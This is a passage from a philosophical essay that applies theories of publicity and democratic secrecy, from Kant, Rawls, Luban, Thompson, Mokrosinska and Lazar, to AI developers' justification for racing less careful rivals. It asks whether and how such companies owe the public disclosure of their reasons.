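In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls distinguishes three levels of publicity. At the first, citizens accept the principles of justice, know that others accept them, and have good reason to believe that their institutions satisfy them. The race rule could easily become common knowledge, because leaders of AI companies already openly endorse versions of it, but it would be harder for everyone to accept. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know whether they will own shares in a developer or only live with the danger. Rawls supposes that they will protect their basic liberties and refuse any agreement that they might find unbearable to keep. They might still accept the risk if the alternative were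 a greater risk from someone more careless. But Rawls has them choose on the assumption that everyone will comply, so they could forbid *all* firms to impose the risk, which would leave no careless rival to justify an exception.

That argument depends on the idealization, and a developer may fairly answer that it doesn't operate in such a society. Some firms break rules, and the authoritarian governments that worry Amodei are not bound by democratic principles. A company can consistently hold that a just society would forbid the race and that, meanwhile, the company should take part in it. Askell and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a wiser civilization would develop AI more cautiously. Under Rawls's test, the race rule still cannot be one of the permanent terms of social life. At most it could be an emergency measure, and the firms relying on it would have to explain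 to the public what would end the emergency.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls also holds that people must be able to tell what a public rule demands and whether others are complying with it. The restated race rule depends on a firm's private judgment of its rivals. Outsiders can compare firms' safety practices, as the Future of Life Institute's graders did, but they cannot readily check that judgment.

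The philosopher G. A. Cohen considered this demand for checkable rules excessive. In wartime Britain, he pointed out, justice required everyone to "do his bit", although nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Often other people could not tell whether someone was doing it, and some could not tell even in their own case, but good faith was enough. Defenders of Rawls can reply by giving up the demand only where the benefits of good-faith efforts far outweigh the burdens. That concession is hard to extend to the AI race, where a firm's honest mistake about its rivals could be ruinous for people who were never consulted.

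The second level concerns the general beliefs about people and institutions that support the principles. Citizens must be able to share these beliefs, which Rawls limits to common sense and uncontroversial science. The race rule does worst at this level because it depends on the forecast that powerful AI is coming whatever one firm does, and on the judgment that the likely winners are less careful. Karpf disputes that powerful AI is inevitable, and the seven graders' comparison of developers is informed opinion, not settled science. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls adds that, other things equal, we should prefer principles that rest on simpler facts and do not need elaborate calculation. A principle forbidding any firm to impose a catastrophic risk without public permission does better by that standard, because it requires only the belief that the danger is real.

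A drawback of this requirement is that a true and urgent forecast may stay controversial until it is too late to act on. A society that relied only on settled beliefs would respond slowly to a new danger. This objection applies to warnings about AI as much as to predictions of its arrival. It may justify temporary measures under uncertainty, but it does not explain why a firm with a stake in the forecast should be the one to take them.

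At the third level, the complete justification must be available in the public culture, though Rawls doesn't expect most citizens to study it. The companies do better here. Anthropic has published its constitution, and Amodei's essays lay out the argument, its premises and some of its costs. But the record is incomplete, because Anthropic's post on its revised policy left out the pressure from competitors.

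Rawls hoped that a society with all three levels of publicity would be free of ideology in Marx's sense, the false beliefs that keep institutions running. One form of ideology is illusion, in which the market's appearance misleads people about what is happening beneath it. The central premise of the race rule is an illusion of this kind if Karpf is right that a few firms fighting for market share make AI look inevitable. If he is wrong, the firms need to show the public why.

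### Must a moral theory be public?

A developer might accept all of this but deny that the test has any authority, because the race rule may be correct but too complicated or frightening for the public to use well. Philosophers have long disputed whether a moral principle can be correct even if it is unfit to be generally known.

Eggleston distinguishes three requirements that writers tend to treat as one. The weakest rules out only *self-effacing* theories, which in some circumstances would require everyone to stop believing them. A stricter one rules out *esoteric* theories, which in some circumstances would require at least one person not to believe them. Rawls's condition is the strictest because it also requires that people openly acknowledge the theory to one another. If a developer thinks that experts should understand its reasoning but the public should not, its view is esoteric but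 not self-effacing.

Eggleston rejects all three requirements. Kurt Baier had called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms, but Eggleston, following Samuel Scheffler, answers that a definition cannot settle the matter. If the word "morality" excludes secret principles, a utilitarian can stop using the word and ask whether the secret principles are better. This reply does not apply to Rawls, who expressly declines to derive his conditions from the meaning of morality and defends them by the merits of the theory they belong to.

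More broadly, Eggleston argues that the publicity condition begs the question and demands too much. It does seem to assume what Sidgwick denied, that correct principles must be suited to public use. Even the mildest version is demanding. If a tyrant were going to kill thousands of hostages unless everybody gave up the belief that promises are binding, many theories, not only utilitarian ones, would imply that people should give it up if they could. It would be odd to conclude that all those theories are false. If Eggleston is right, nobody can refute the developer just by showing that its principle is unfit for publicity. But the developer would still have to show that the principle is correct and that hiding it does more good than harm.

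De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They also concede, as their critic Brad Hooker notes, that consequentialists have strong reasons to be open in most circumstances. A developer relying on their argument would have to show that its case was an exception and that the secret was likely to last, which few companies can count on when their employees can leave for a rival.

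The economist Bryan Caplan turned their argument against Singer, one of its authors. Singer is known for demanding a great deal of the rich, but he later promoted a giving target of roughly 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan suspects him of understating what utilitarianism requires so as not to put people off. The charge is hard to prove, and Singer has hardly hidden the doctrine. In an interview quoted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, he mentions that a later book gives it a whole chapter and urges listeners to order it. But anyone who publicly defends useful concealment invites the same suspicion. If a developer admitted giving the public a simplified account for the public's own good, people would start to wonder whether it had simplified its other reassurances too.

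Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, defends a consequentialism that judges acts by rules rather than one by one. He holds that moral rules must be suitable for acknowledging openly, teaching to children and justifying one's conduct to others. He points out that the view he opposes also judges blame and punishment by their results, so an act could be right even though everyone else ought to punish it, a conclusion Sidgwick had accepted. Hooker thinks that a rule people cannot use to justify their conduct to one another cannot determine what is right. A developer who tells the people it endangers that they could not follow its reasons has given them no justification, however good those reasons may be.

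Kogelmann (2021) argues in *Secret Government* that the drawbacks of transparency in government are as weighty as the arguments for it, and that there is sometimes a strong case for more opaque institutions. In a chapter titled *Putting the Philosopher in the Model*, he examines the demand that everyone in a just society have access to everything the philosopher says about it, including *A Theory of Justice* itself. He finds that this demand can be read in many ways, each with deep trade-offs. Insisting on it would change how philosophers must work, though for worthwhile ends.

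Kogelmann's doubts bear more on the third level, the full justification, than on the first. They might support a developer's decision not to publish every internal memo or risk estimate, but they give it little ground for hiding the principle itself. The case for secrecy also depends on what the developer means by saying that the public couldn't handle the reasoning. If some details would help people build weapons, the company can withhold them under a rule it announces, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. If the argument is merely difficult, the company can publish it for the few who will work through it, which is all Rawls asks. If the worry is that people would understand the argument and then vote to stop the company, secrecy protects its plan from the people with the best claim to oppose it.

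## Luban and Thompson in the 1990s: why it is not enough that a rule could be disclosed

The head of an AI company could apply Kant's formula or Rawls's condition, decide that the company's rule passes, and tell nobody. David Luban addressed this problem by tying the thought experiment to real disclosure. His chapter *The Publicity Principle* (1996) begins with Kant's appeal to people to have the courage to use their own understanding. Luban calls this a subversive ideal, because political leaders have nearly always wanted their subjects to defer to them. Plato held that governments need noble lies to win citizens' loyalty, and Machiavelli held that a successful prince must be ready to lie. Anyone who demands disclosure has to believe that ordinary citizens can judge political questions for themselves, which Luban describes as the Enlightenment's article of faith.

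### Three grades of publicity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Luban's three grades of publicity from least to most demanding. A rule is *general knowledge* if each person knows it or could find it out. It is *mutual knowledge* if each person also knows that the others know it. It is under *critical debate* if people actively discuss it.

Suppose an AI company prints the relaxation rule, "We loosen a promised safeguard when a rival gains ground without it", on page 40 of a policy that anyone can download. The rule is general knowledge in the weak sense, even if only a few specialists read that far. If newspapers quote the passage, legislators, customers and the company's own engineers learn of it, and each can assume the others have too. An engineer who dislikes the rule will find it easier to object if she knows her colleagues have read it. Debate starts when people raise their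 objections with the company and somebody there has to reply.

A rule can be mutual knowledge and still be off limits for discussion. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a study of government secrecy, gives the example of Stalin's Soviet Union, where everyone knew that certain acts could send them to a labor camp. The Communist Party wanted people to know this because fear kept them obedient, but it never published the list of offenses, since that would have exposed the list to criticism.

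Critical debate is the most appealing grade, but according to the encyclopedia it is ambiguous. If a rule only has to be suitable for debate, almost any rule qualifies. If it has to win the debate, the result depends on who takes part, and a real public may approve an unjust rule. So disclosure can't replace a judgment about whether a rule is just, but it may change how rule-makers behave, and Luban relies on that effect.

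### Expecting to be asked

Luban argues that the best way to make officials choose policies that *could* withstand publicity is to make it likely that their policies will have to withstand it. He might be right. Suppose an AI company is two weeks behind on its safety tests when a rival announces a launch, and an executive cancels the remaining tests. If she checks her decision with Kant's formula, she chooses the wording of the maxim, imagines the public, and decides how that public would react. At each step she can steer toward the answer she wants. She might settle on "we adapt our testing schedule to circumstances", which nobody would object to. If she knows that she will have to publish which tests she canceled and why, she can't choose the wording as freely, and she may decide to run the tests after all.

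John Stuart Mill made a similar claim about voting in 1861. He thought that being watched by the public does some good even if the public is uneducated and does not win the argument, because a person who expects to be questioned must work out beforehand "what he shall say if called to account for his actions". He thought this made conduct that nobody could plausibly defend less likely.

The claim is empirical, and it has an obvious weak point. Officials who expect to be watched may behave better, but they may also hide their worst conduct more carefully. According to the encyclopedia, civil servants subject to freedom of information laws may stop writing things down and settle delicate matters in conversation. Our executive could do the same by canceling the tests over the phone. A disclosure rule that covers only existing documents rewards people for producing fewer of them, so a rule that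 follows Luban's reasoning would have to require someone to write the reasons down.

Some people object that the public is too ignorant to judge such matters. Luban replies that this matters only if the leaders are less ignorant. "No doubt the Wise are few; and the leaders are few", he writes, but it does not follow that the leaders are wise. He suggests looking at how a society selects its leaders. If the selection is unrelated to wisdom, or works against it, leaders have no reason to think their ideas less foolish than the public's.

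The leaders of AI companies surely know more than the public about how their models work, and much of their job is technical. But they reached their positions by founding companies, raising money and attracting talented staff. Success at these things takes ability, but it is little evidence that a person can judge how much danger other people should have to accept. Competition may even select against caution, because a founder who worries a lot about catastrophe is less likely to start an AI company, or to stay among the leaders if she does. Leaders who invoke their expertise to justify secrecy therefore have a stronger case for keeping a model's weaknesses secret than for keeping secret the rule under which they release it.

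### Whose resistance counts against the race rule

Luban also amended Kant's test itself, so that self-defeat counts as a sign of injustice only if the resistance that causes it rests at least partly on morally justified grounds. The encyclopedia adds that people may distrust a doctrine merely because they prefer simple and undemanding ones, and distrust of that kind would not meet Luban's condition.

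The race rule is "We build what may be catastrophic, because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first." To apply the repaired test, we have to consider who might resist the rule and why.

Rivals would probably react first, and mostly for commercial reasons. A company that speeds up to win a larger market can frustrate the plan, but its reaction no more shows that the plan is unjust than a criminal's flight shows that a police raid is unjust. A rival that sincerely thinks of itself as the careful one is harder to dismiss. It would speed up for the same reason the first company gives for racing, and if that reason justifies the first company in racing, it also justifies the rival in resisting. The first company could escape this symmetry only by showing, with evidence outsiders can check, that its judgment about who is careless is better.

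Employees could defeat the plan by leaving, since their skills are scarce. A researcher's departure would count against the rule if she refused to expose her neighbors to a danger that her employer itself calls catastrophic, but not if she left for a higher salary. But the announcement might not persuade many employees to leave, because leaders of AI companies have published versions of the race rule and most staff presumably knew the argument when they took the job.

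A regulator would defeat the rule's purpose by restricting the company that announced it but not its competitors. This counts against the rule if the regulator acts because the company's safeguards are inadequate, but not if it acts because a competitor has more influence in government.

The citizens who carry the risk have the best grounds to object, because they did not choose it and most of them will have no say in its size. They also have the least direct power over the company. Some of them would resist only because the case for racing is complicated and frightening, and a developer may be tempted to say this of the whole public, which would put the public's objection in the same class as a taste for simple doctrines. Others would understand the argument and reject it, either because they doubt the forecast behind it or because they think nobody may take such a gamble on their behalf.

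Luban's repair thus makes the race rule look a little better toward rivals and somewhat worse toward citizens. The reaction most likely to frustrate the rule is a general acceleration, which is largely self-interested. The reaction with the strongest moral grounds would frustrate the rule only if that reaction led to a restriction on one company. The rule would fail the test if a developer kept quiet about it because it expected citizens to object and stop it, but no developer that openly avows the rule is in that position.

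This sorting depends on knowing why people resist. A company can guess, but it has an interest in concluding that its critics are confused. It can find out only by announcing the rule and listening to the replies, so the repaired test is much harder to carry out in private than Kant's original.

### What an audience does to an argument

Listening to replies is useful only if the exchange is a good one, and political scientists disagree about whether an audience improves an argument. The social theorist Jon Elster thinks it generally does, even when speakers are insincere, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". In his account, representatives stop admitting that a policy benefits them personally because their audience expects them to talk about the common good. Once they have given an impartial argument, they look like opportunists if they abandon it when it no longer suits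 them. Eventually they may come to believe it, because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and think another.

The demand for consistency seems the most useful part of this account for judging a race. A company that has told the public it is racing because its rivals are careless will find it awkward to keep racing after those rivals adopt stricter safeguards than its own. Others can hold the company to that reason even if it gave the reason cynically.

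The evidence for Elster's view is mixed. According to the encyclopedia, Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union already appealed to more than self-interest behind closed doors, and that publicity risked making their arguments more self-interested. Nina Eliasoph observed something similar among activists, who spoke of justice in private and of their own interests in public. The encyclopedia warns against generalizing from these results. Still, a company resembles Naurin's lobbyists more than Elster's legislators, because audiences expect a business to look after itself, so publicity probably restrains its arguments less.

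An audience can also make a discussion worse. James Madison said that if members of the 1787 convention that drafted the American constitution had committed themselves publicly, they would have felt bound to keep their positions, and that secrecy left them free to change their minds. In a study of whether central banks should release the minutes of their board meetings, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage showed that publicity makes experts with careers to protect less willing to disagree with a respected colleague who has already spoken. Simone Chambers accepts that speaking in public forces people to give better reasons, and reasons that refer to the public interest, but thinks it also encourages shallow and manipulative ones.

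All of these effects could occur in a meeting about whether to release a risky model. A safety researcher with doubts about a test result may stay silent if a transcript will appear online. An executive who has already promised a launch date may defend it against good evidence. In public, it is easier to say that a hostile power must not win than to compare two companies' security measures.

In a paper that the Federation of American Scientists summarized, Eric Lane, Frederick Schwarz and Emily Berman call the assumption that closed doors produce candor "a highly contestable view of human nature" and argue that secrecy may discourage frank speech. If dissenters at a company know that nobody outside will ever hear of their objections, the company may be easier to run but no more honest. *Why the deliberative ideal justifies publicity* accepts that publicity can damage deliberation but argues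 that this is not enough to justify secrecy.

Pozen finds four benefits in the literature on government secrecy. Secrecy can improve deliberation, keep information from enemies, protect people's privacy, and save the expense of deciding case by case what to release. In *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) argues that privacy is a poor argument for governments, since they must account to citizens, though private groups may have some claim to it. Pozen also notes two harms of secrecy. It shuts out criticism, which leads to worse policies even when the people keeping the secret are perfectly virtuous, and it gives them more room for personal gain when they aren't. Bruno adds that disclosure itself can serve powerful people and special interests, and can spread distrust. He concludes that merely requiring disclosure is seldom enough, and proposes letting adversaries of those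 in power challenge secrets that the powerful cannot justify.

Kogelmann goes further and would have legislators deliberate behind closed doors. An Independent Institute review of his book identifies its two themes as honest discussion among elites and the pressures on elected officials who must report to constituents and seek reelection. But Kogelmann's proposal includes outside checks on the closed body and careful selection of its members, so his argument supports secret meetings within an accountable institution much more than it supports an institution that simply prefers to meet in secret.

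Elster thinks the framers of a constitution should talk privately in committee and then defend the result in an open assembly, so that their discussions are serious but any bargain they strike must withstand public scrutiny. This arrangement answers most of the objections to deliberating before an audience and still satisfies Luban's argument, which requires officials to expect that their decisions and reasons will become public but allows them to meet in private. An AI company could let its staff argue freely about a release and then publish the decision, the reasons for it and the strongest objection anyone raised.

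### Secrets that citizens can authorize

Elster's arrangement requires a decision that can be made public once the private talks are over, but some decisions stop working if anyone announces them. Amy Gutmann, a political theorist, and Dennis Thompson discuss such cases in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), and Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) covers them at greater length.

Gutmann and Thompson hold that people who impose a decision on others owe them reasons they can understand. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen 2009) recounts their later example, the Iraq War. Before the 2003 invasion, the American government argued publicly, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Neither claim turned out to be true. Gutmann and Thompson conclude that when a government's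 main reason for war proves false, this undermines the justification for the war and calls into question whether the government respects its citizens.

The Iraq case resembles the race rule. A developer that says its rivals are careless may be relying on private conversations, rumors from recruits or its own tests of competing models. The public hears the conclusion and must take the evidence on trust. The developer may be sincere, as many people who believed Iraq had the weapons were, and still be wrong in a way that outsiders could have noticed.

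Thompson starts from a dilemma. Democracy needs publicity so that citizens can hold leaders to account, but some policies work less well, or not at all, once the public knows about them. Announcing a currency devaluation in advance, for example, would defeat the plan. A democracy could give up either the policy or accountability, but Thompson looks for a way to lift the secrecy just enough to keep some of both.

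One way is to limit how long the secret lasts. Officials act in secret, then disclose what they did once disclosure no longer harms the policy but while citizens can still judge them. Chinen notes that governments may release documents decades after they could have helped hold a decision-maker to account. Pozen thinks the important moment comes earlier, while officials are still forming a policy, because outsiders can influence it only then. An assassination plot that citizens learn of just after the killing has been a deep secret for all practical purposes.

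Thompson also considers limits on the extent of secrecy, through three kinds of partial secret. The first is the American military's former "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which compelled gay service members to keep silent. The second is people's discretion about politicians' private lives when these have no bearing on their policies. The third is *acoustic separation*, in which different audiences hear different rules. For example, the public learns that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while the courts accept several defenses based on ignorance.

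A company might want to copy this last model by telling the public that a safeguard is firm while telling its managers when they may relax it. Courts that quietly accept a plea of ignorance are more lenient to the people who were not told about the exception, whereas the company's hidden exception would expose people to a danger from which they think they are safe.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Thompson's most important limit is *second-order publicity*, under which officials may keep some content secret but must openly debate and justify the rules on what may be secret. Chinen quotes the two conditions, that a secret must promote democratic discussion of the merits of a policy and that citizens and their accountable representatives must be able to deliberate about whether it does. Gutmann and Thompson had already written that the need for secrecy is not a sufficient justification by itself,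 and that whether a secret is necessary, and in what form, must also be open to public deliberation.

Refusals under freedom of information laws show how this can work. An agency that withholds a document normally has to give the reason, such as state security or a third party's privacy. If giving the reason, or even admitting that the document exists, would reveal the content, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny its existence, which American law calls a Glomar response. Even then, the agency can announce the rule behind its refusal without any loss: "We will neither confirm nor deny that a document exists when a legitimate ground protects it and an answer would defeat that ground." According to the encyclopedia, there is nothing wrong with such a rule as long as people can publicly discuss the legitimate grounds and procedures exist to check how officials apply them.

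An AI company does something comparable when it declines to comment on unreleased models. The refusal is reasonable if the company has explained which questions it won't answer and why, and if it gives the same reply whether or not it has bad news to hide. But if the company refuses to discuss more and more subjects as they become embarrassing, its refusals help hide that it is following the concealment rule, "We present ourselves as open while that helps us, and plan to close later."

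The wording of a refusal does not make it legitimate. The Polish government refused to confirm or deny that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had run secret prisons on its territory between 2002 and 2004. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska 2022) reports that Polish leaders saw their alliance with the United States as protection against Russia and considered the secrecy necessary for national security. Citizens may well have known that intelligence services keep secrets, but this gave them no reason to suspect that prisoners were undergoing "enhanced interrogation" in their country.

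Gutmann and Thompson call a secret *shallow* if citizens know it exists but not what it contains, and *deep* if they don't know there is anything to ask about, which leaves them at the mercy of the people who keep it. The distinction goes back to the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied it to private dealings such as contracts. In her example, an employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance can decide whether to press for details, but one who has never heard of the meeting cannot.

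Pozen shows that second-order publicity does not always keep secrets shallow. Gutmann and Thompson give the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War as an example of a deep secret. Everyone knew that the country was at war and that the military would keep some of its methods secret, and the public had in effect accepted a rule permitting this, but nobody expected the rule to cover experiments on people. Pozen concludes that a published rule gives people real notice only of the kinds of secret they could have foreseen when they accepted it.

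He therefore treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they learn it. This works well for companies. If only three executives know that they decided to skip a safety test, the secret is very deep. It is shallower if the company's safety staff also know, shallower still if a regulator does, and shallowest if the public knows that the company skipped some test and only the technical details remain confidential. Each step adds people who can object on different grounds, and the company discloses nothing dangerous at any step.

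Whether a secret is deep or shallow depends on how we describe it, just as the result of Kant's test depends on how we describe the maxim. Pozen observes that the atomic bomb was a shallow secret if described as a weapons program, which everyone expected, and a deep one if described as a nuclear weapons program. Similarly, a company discloses very little by admitting that its release process includes "competitive considerations". People can deliberate about such a rule only if the description includes the feature they would object to, such as a willingness to release a model before its tests are finished.

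Thompson acknowledges that second-order publicity does not work in two kinds of case. In the first, even a general discussion of a policy would destroy its effect. In the second, people would dispute a particular feature of one decision, officials cannot disclose that feature without spoiling the plan, and nobody can undo the result. A developer that plans to release a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) before a rival does the same could face the second kind. It could discuss its general rule on releases in advance, but the dispute is about this particular model and which tests it has passed. Announcing the plan would alert the rival, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, so disclosure a month later would be too late to prevent the release.

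In such cases Thompson sees only two feasible solutions. Trusted representatives can review the policy in private, or the public can debate it in general terms. He admits that neither usually provides adequate accountability, and takes this as a further reason to build openness into the design of institutions. For the developer with the weights, private review seems much better. An outside reviewer who sees the test results before the release can still stop or delay it, whereas a general debate about open weights would not show whether this model was safe. Much then depends on who chooses the reviewer and whether the reviewer can speak up.

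### Who decides that a secret is necessary

Officials who control secrets have obvious reasons to think them necessary. The political theorist Rahul Sagar has written that they can easily exaggerate the need for secrecy, and Mokrosinska links this to a general tendency to classify too much. She gives the example of the British Cabinet's discussions in March 2003 about going to war in Iraq. The government refused to release the minutes, arguing that ministers must be able to challenge one another in private, and used a veto that the law reserves for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner, who oversees the law, pointed out that the most significant Cabinet meetings would always count as exceptional. If ministers kept using the veto this way, hardly any such minutes would appear within 30 years.

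Mokrosinska objects to the appeal to necessity itself, not just to its abuse. Defenders of necessary secrets usually say that governments have a duty to be open, but that the duty gives way once the harm from openness passes some threshold. She replies that officials can keep lowering the threshold. When a threat arises that nobody foresaw, they argue that they must lower it, and they can make the same argument about each new threat until no limit remains. A democratic government has authority only within principles that limit it, and no principle can limit a permission that expands whenever officials think it must. She concludes that necessity cannot give a government the authority to keep secrets. At most, citizens may *vindicate* a secret afterwards, a term she takes from David Owen. This means that they have no reason, all things considered, to regret what the government did, although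 it had no right to do it.

Her conclusion applies to Gutmann and Thompson too. She says public debate about whether a secret is necessary does not help if necessity can't authorize secrets. In a shorter version of the argument on the Blog of the APA, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), she leaves open how a political community could express its approval after the fact. Courts might exempt officials from punishment, or the public might excuse them.

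This criticism seems too severe. Mokrosinska builds on arguments about torture, where it is plausible that any rule with exceptions would corrupt the prohibition, but openness isn't a prohibition of that kind. Few people think that a government violates a basic duty by hiding the names of its undercover agents, and a rule that permits this does not make it harder to condemn other secrets. If the duty is to let citizens hold their rulers to account, keeping a secret that citizens have authorized in advance by an open rule can fulfill that duty. Her own alternative is close to this position. She allows that a democratic government's authority extends to secrets whose content citizens don't know, but only if citizens know that the secrets exist and can demand oversight. This excludes deep secrets, among which she counts the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

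Her point about moving thresholds is more persuasive, and it applies to the AI race even where nothing is secret. The necessity argument also suspends an ordinary duty, not to endanger other people, on the ground that something worse would otherwise happen. The threat is always a rival, and there will nearly always be another one. A developer that accepts some risk because one careless competitor is close behind can accept more when a second appears. It can call each step necessary, and unless it has said in advance what it will not do whatever its rivals do, nobody can tell when it has gone too far.

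Vindication is also of little use to a developer that keeps its reasons secret. People can approve of a gamble in hindsight only if they learn that somebody took it, what the odds seemed to be and what the alternatives were. A company that raced and caused no disaster might say that events had proved it right, but if it never disclosed how close it came to disaster, the public could not tell whether it had judged the risk well or been lucky.

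### The four tests compared

Luban and Thompson discuss officials. Their tests require real people who can ask questions, while Kant's and Rawls's require only imagined people. Gutmann and Thompson are in the same row because the later article develops the same test.

| Test | What it examines | Before whom | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant (1795) | The maxim behind an action that affects other people's rights | An imagined, rational public | Announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose |
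| Rawls (1971) | Principles for a society's main institutions | Citizens who all know the principles and know that the others accept them | The principle could not serve as a shared public standard, for instance because it works only while most people reject it |
| Luban (1996) | Official policies that are likely to face real disclosure | The actual public, at best in open debate | Disclosure would defeat the policy because people resist it on morally justified grounds |
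| Gutmann and Thompson (1996), Thompson (1999) | Secrets, and the rules that permit them | Citizens and their accountable representatives | Nobody outside can deliberate about whether the secret is justified |

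## Which test binds a private company in the AI race

Luban and Thompson wrote about legislators, ministers and heads of agencies, who get their power from citizens, whereas the chief executive of an AI developer gets it from founders and investors. Someone could therefore accept everything Luban and Thompson ask of officials and still think a company need only pass the hypothetical test.

### Why a company might owe no disclosure

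Bruno bases one kind of duty to disclose on representation. Officials act in the public's name, so they must account to the public for what they do. A company acts in its owners' name and accounts to them. Its customers can leave, its employees can resign, and it has to obey the law like anyone else, so on this view it needs no further controls.

The law also protects trade secrets, so a developer that spends two years finding a cheaper way to train a model may keep the method to itself. If it had to publish the method, fewer companies would pay for such research. The hypothetical test permits this secrecy, because any company could openly state the rule "we keep to ourselves the methods that we paid to discover". Other details are dangerous to publish, such as the prompts that get a model to help with a nerve agent. Nobody should have to publish these, because publication could not be undone.

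Publicity can also hurt the people it exposes. It protects citizens from more powerful officials, but private people who take part in public life may need protection from their fellow citizens. A law that made every association publish its members and donors would do the most harm to supporters of unpopular causes. Bruno partly accepts this point and would let small donors to election campaigns stay anonymous, because they are more vulnerable to threats than large donors. An engineer who argued against a release inside her company might fairly ask for the same protection.

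A company could withhold all of these methods, prompts and names and still publish the race rule, which is its reason for building dangerous AI before less careful rivals do. Only the argument from office would justify keeping the rule itself private.

Even that argument does not excuse a company from the hypothetical test. Kant called his formula a principle of public law, but he worded it to cover all actions that affect the rights of others. Postema (1995) notes that Kant's demand that people submit their judgments to their rational peers was not limited to politics either. The dispute is over whether a company owes the public anything beyond passing the hypothetical test.

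### Power without an office

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain on power, not office. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Anyone who uses such power to govern others when the stakes are high, whether a state or a company, has to justify what they use it for, how they use it and who gave them the right. Good results can justify only what the power is used for. Lazar thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

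People can judge how someone uses power, and by what right, only if they can find out who makes decisions and how. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement and illustrates it with a town that wants 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, the town tells only the people chosen, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter, and you have no way of knowing whether she has the authority to do so. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. A developer would be in the constable's position if it released a dangerous model and could say only that a government had approved it in private.

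Lazar's requirement covers power that *governs*, meaning power that sets, applies and enforces an institution's rules. A developer governs its users when it decides which requests its model will refuse, but it is less clear that it governs anyone by racing. A chemical plant that may explode endangers its neighbors without governing them. But a regulator usually decides how much risk the plant may impose, whereas AI developers have largely decided this for themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private rule-setting with public effects as de facto public authority without the ordinary ways of authorizing it. A developer that sets the acceptable chance of a catastrophe is doing a regulator's job without holding public office, so we can reasonably ask of it what we would ask of a regulator.

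A company that keeps its race rule private cannot claim that legislators have accepted it, because legislators can permit only what they know about. Their silence does not amount to permission, even if they can take the job back whenever they like.

Bruno reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to liberty. When someone infringes a basic freedom, such as privacy or bodily integrity, he thinks the public must be able to learn the facts and judge the justification. He applies this to private prisons, employers who threaten workers for organizing, and technology companies that collect personal data. Some private actors may have strong claims to privacy, but he considers disclosure obligatory for "large, powerful institutions" that restrict people's liberty. His examples mostly concern infringements that have already happened, while a race exposes people to a harm that may never happen. Lazar's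 account helps extend the argument to such cases, because he counts protection from the *risk* of wrongful interference as part of liberty. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger owes the stranger an explanation even if the gun doesn't go off.

Developers also take on duties by the way they justify themselves. Bruno holds that groups with no official mandate, such as civil society organizations, owe something to the people they claim to represent. A developer that says it is racing to protect humanity from careless rivals claims to act for everybody, unlike a software company that says it wants to make money. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by the chief executives of AI companies and finds that they present artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, as inevitable and their firms as indispensable,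 without naming the firms as commercial actors. A company could escape Bruno's duty by giving up the claim to act for humanity, but it would then have to give up the race rule too, because the rule justifies the danger by a benefit to the public.

A company that follows the race rule is also a judge in its own case, and it stands to make a great deal of money if it finds its rivals careless. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, puts the burden on those who want to build AGI to show that the risks are manageable, rather than on critics to show that they are not. A company cannot meet that burden by convincing itself. Mokrosinska makes the related point that government secrecy cuts off debate just when people disagree about whether a necessity exists. Karpf and the developers have the same disagreement.

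Managed care in the United States, where insurers decide which treatments to pay for, offers a precedent for demanding actual publicity from private companies. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed a standard for it called "accountability for reasonableness." *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* summarizes its four conditions. The reasons for a decision must be ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant, the decision and its reasons must be publicly accessible, people must be able to challenge the decision, and there must be some way to enforce these requirements. Like AI developers, insurers hold no public office and have trade secrets. If anything, the demand is easier to justify for an AI developer, because insurers' decisions mostly affect their own members, while an AI developer's decisions can affect people who never use its products.

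### Guessing what the public would say

A company might accept all this and promise to think harder about what the public would say. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) recounts the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justification as solitary reasoning, addressed to nobody in particular, and justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. Habermas wanted an actual discussion with those people, whereas a recent proposal for AI systems offers a "soft" version of the second kind, in which the system models their counterarguments in advance.

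There is a little evidence about how well a company can guess what the public wants. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI "constitution". According to Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The overlap is a crude measure, and two different groups of citizens might also agree on only half. The experiment was about how a chatbot should behave, a very different question from whether to race. Still, Anthropic's published principles that year drew on respected sources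 such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the people it consulted wanted something noticeably different.

### Two labs that each pass alone

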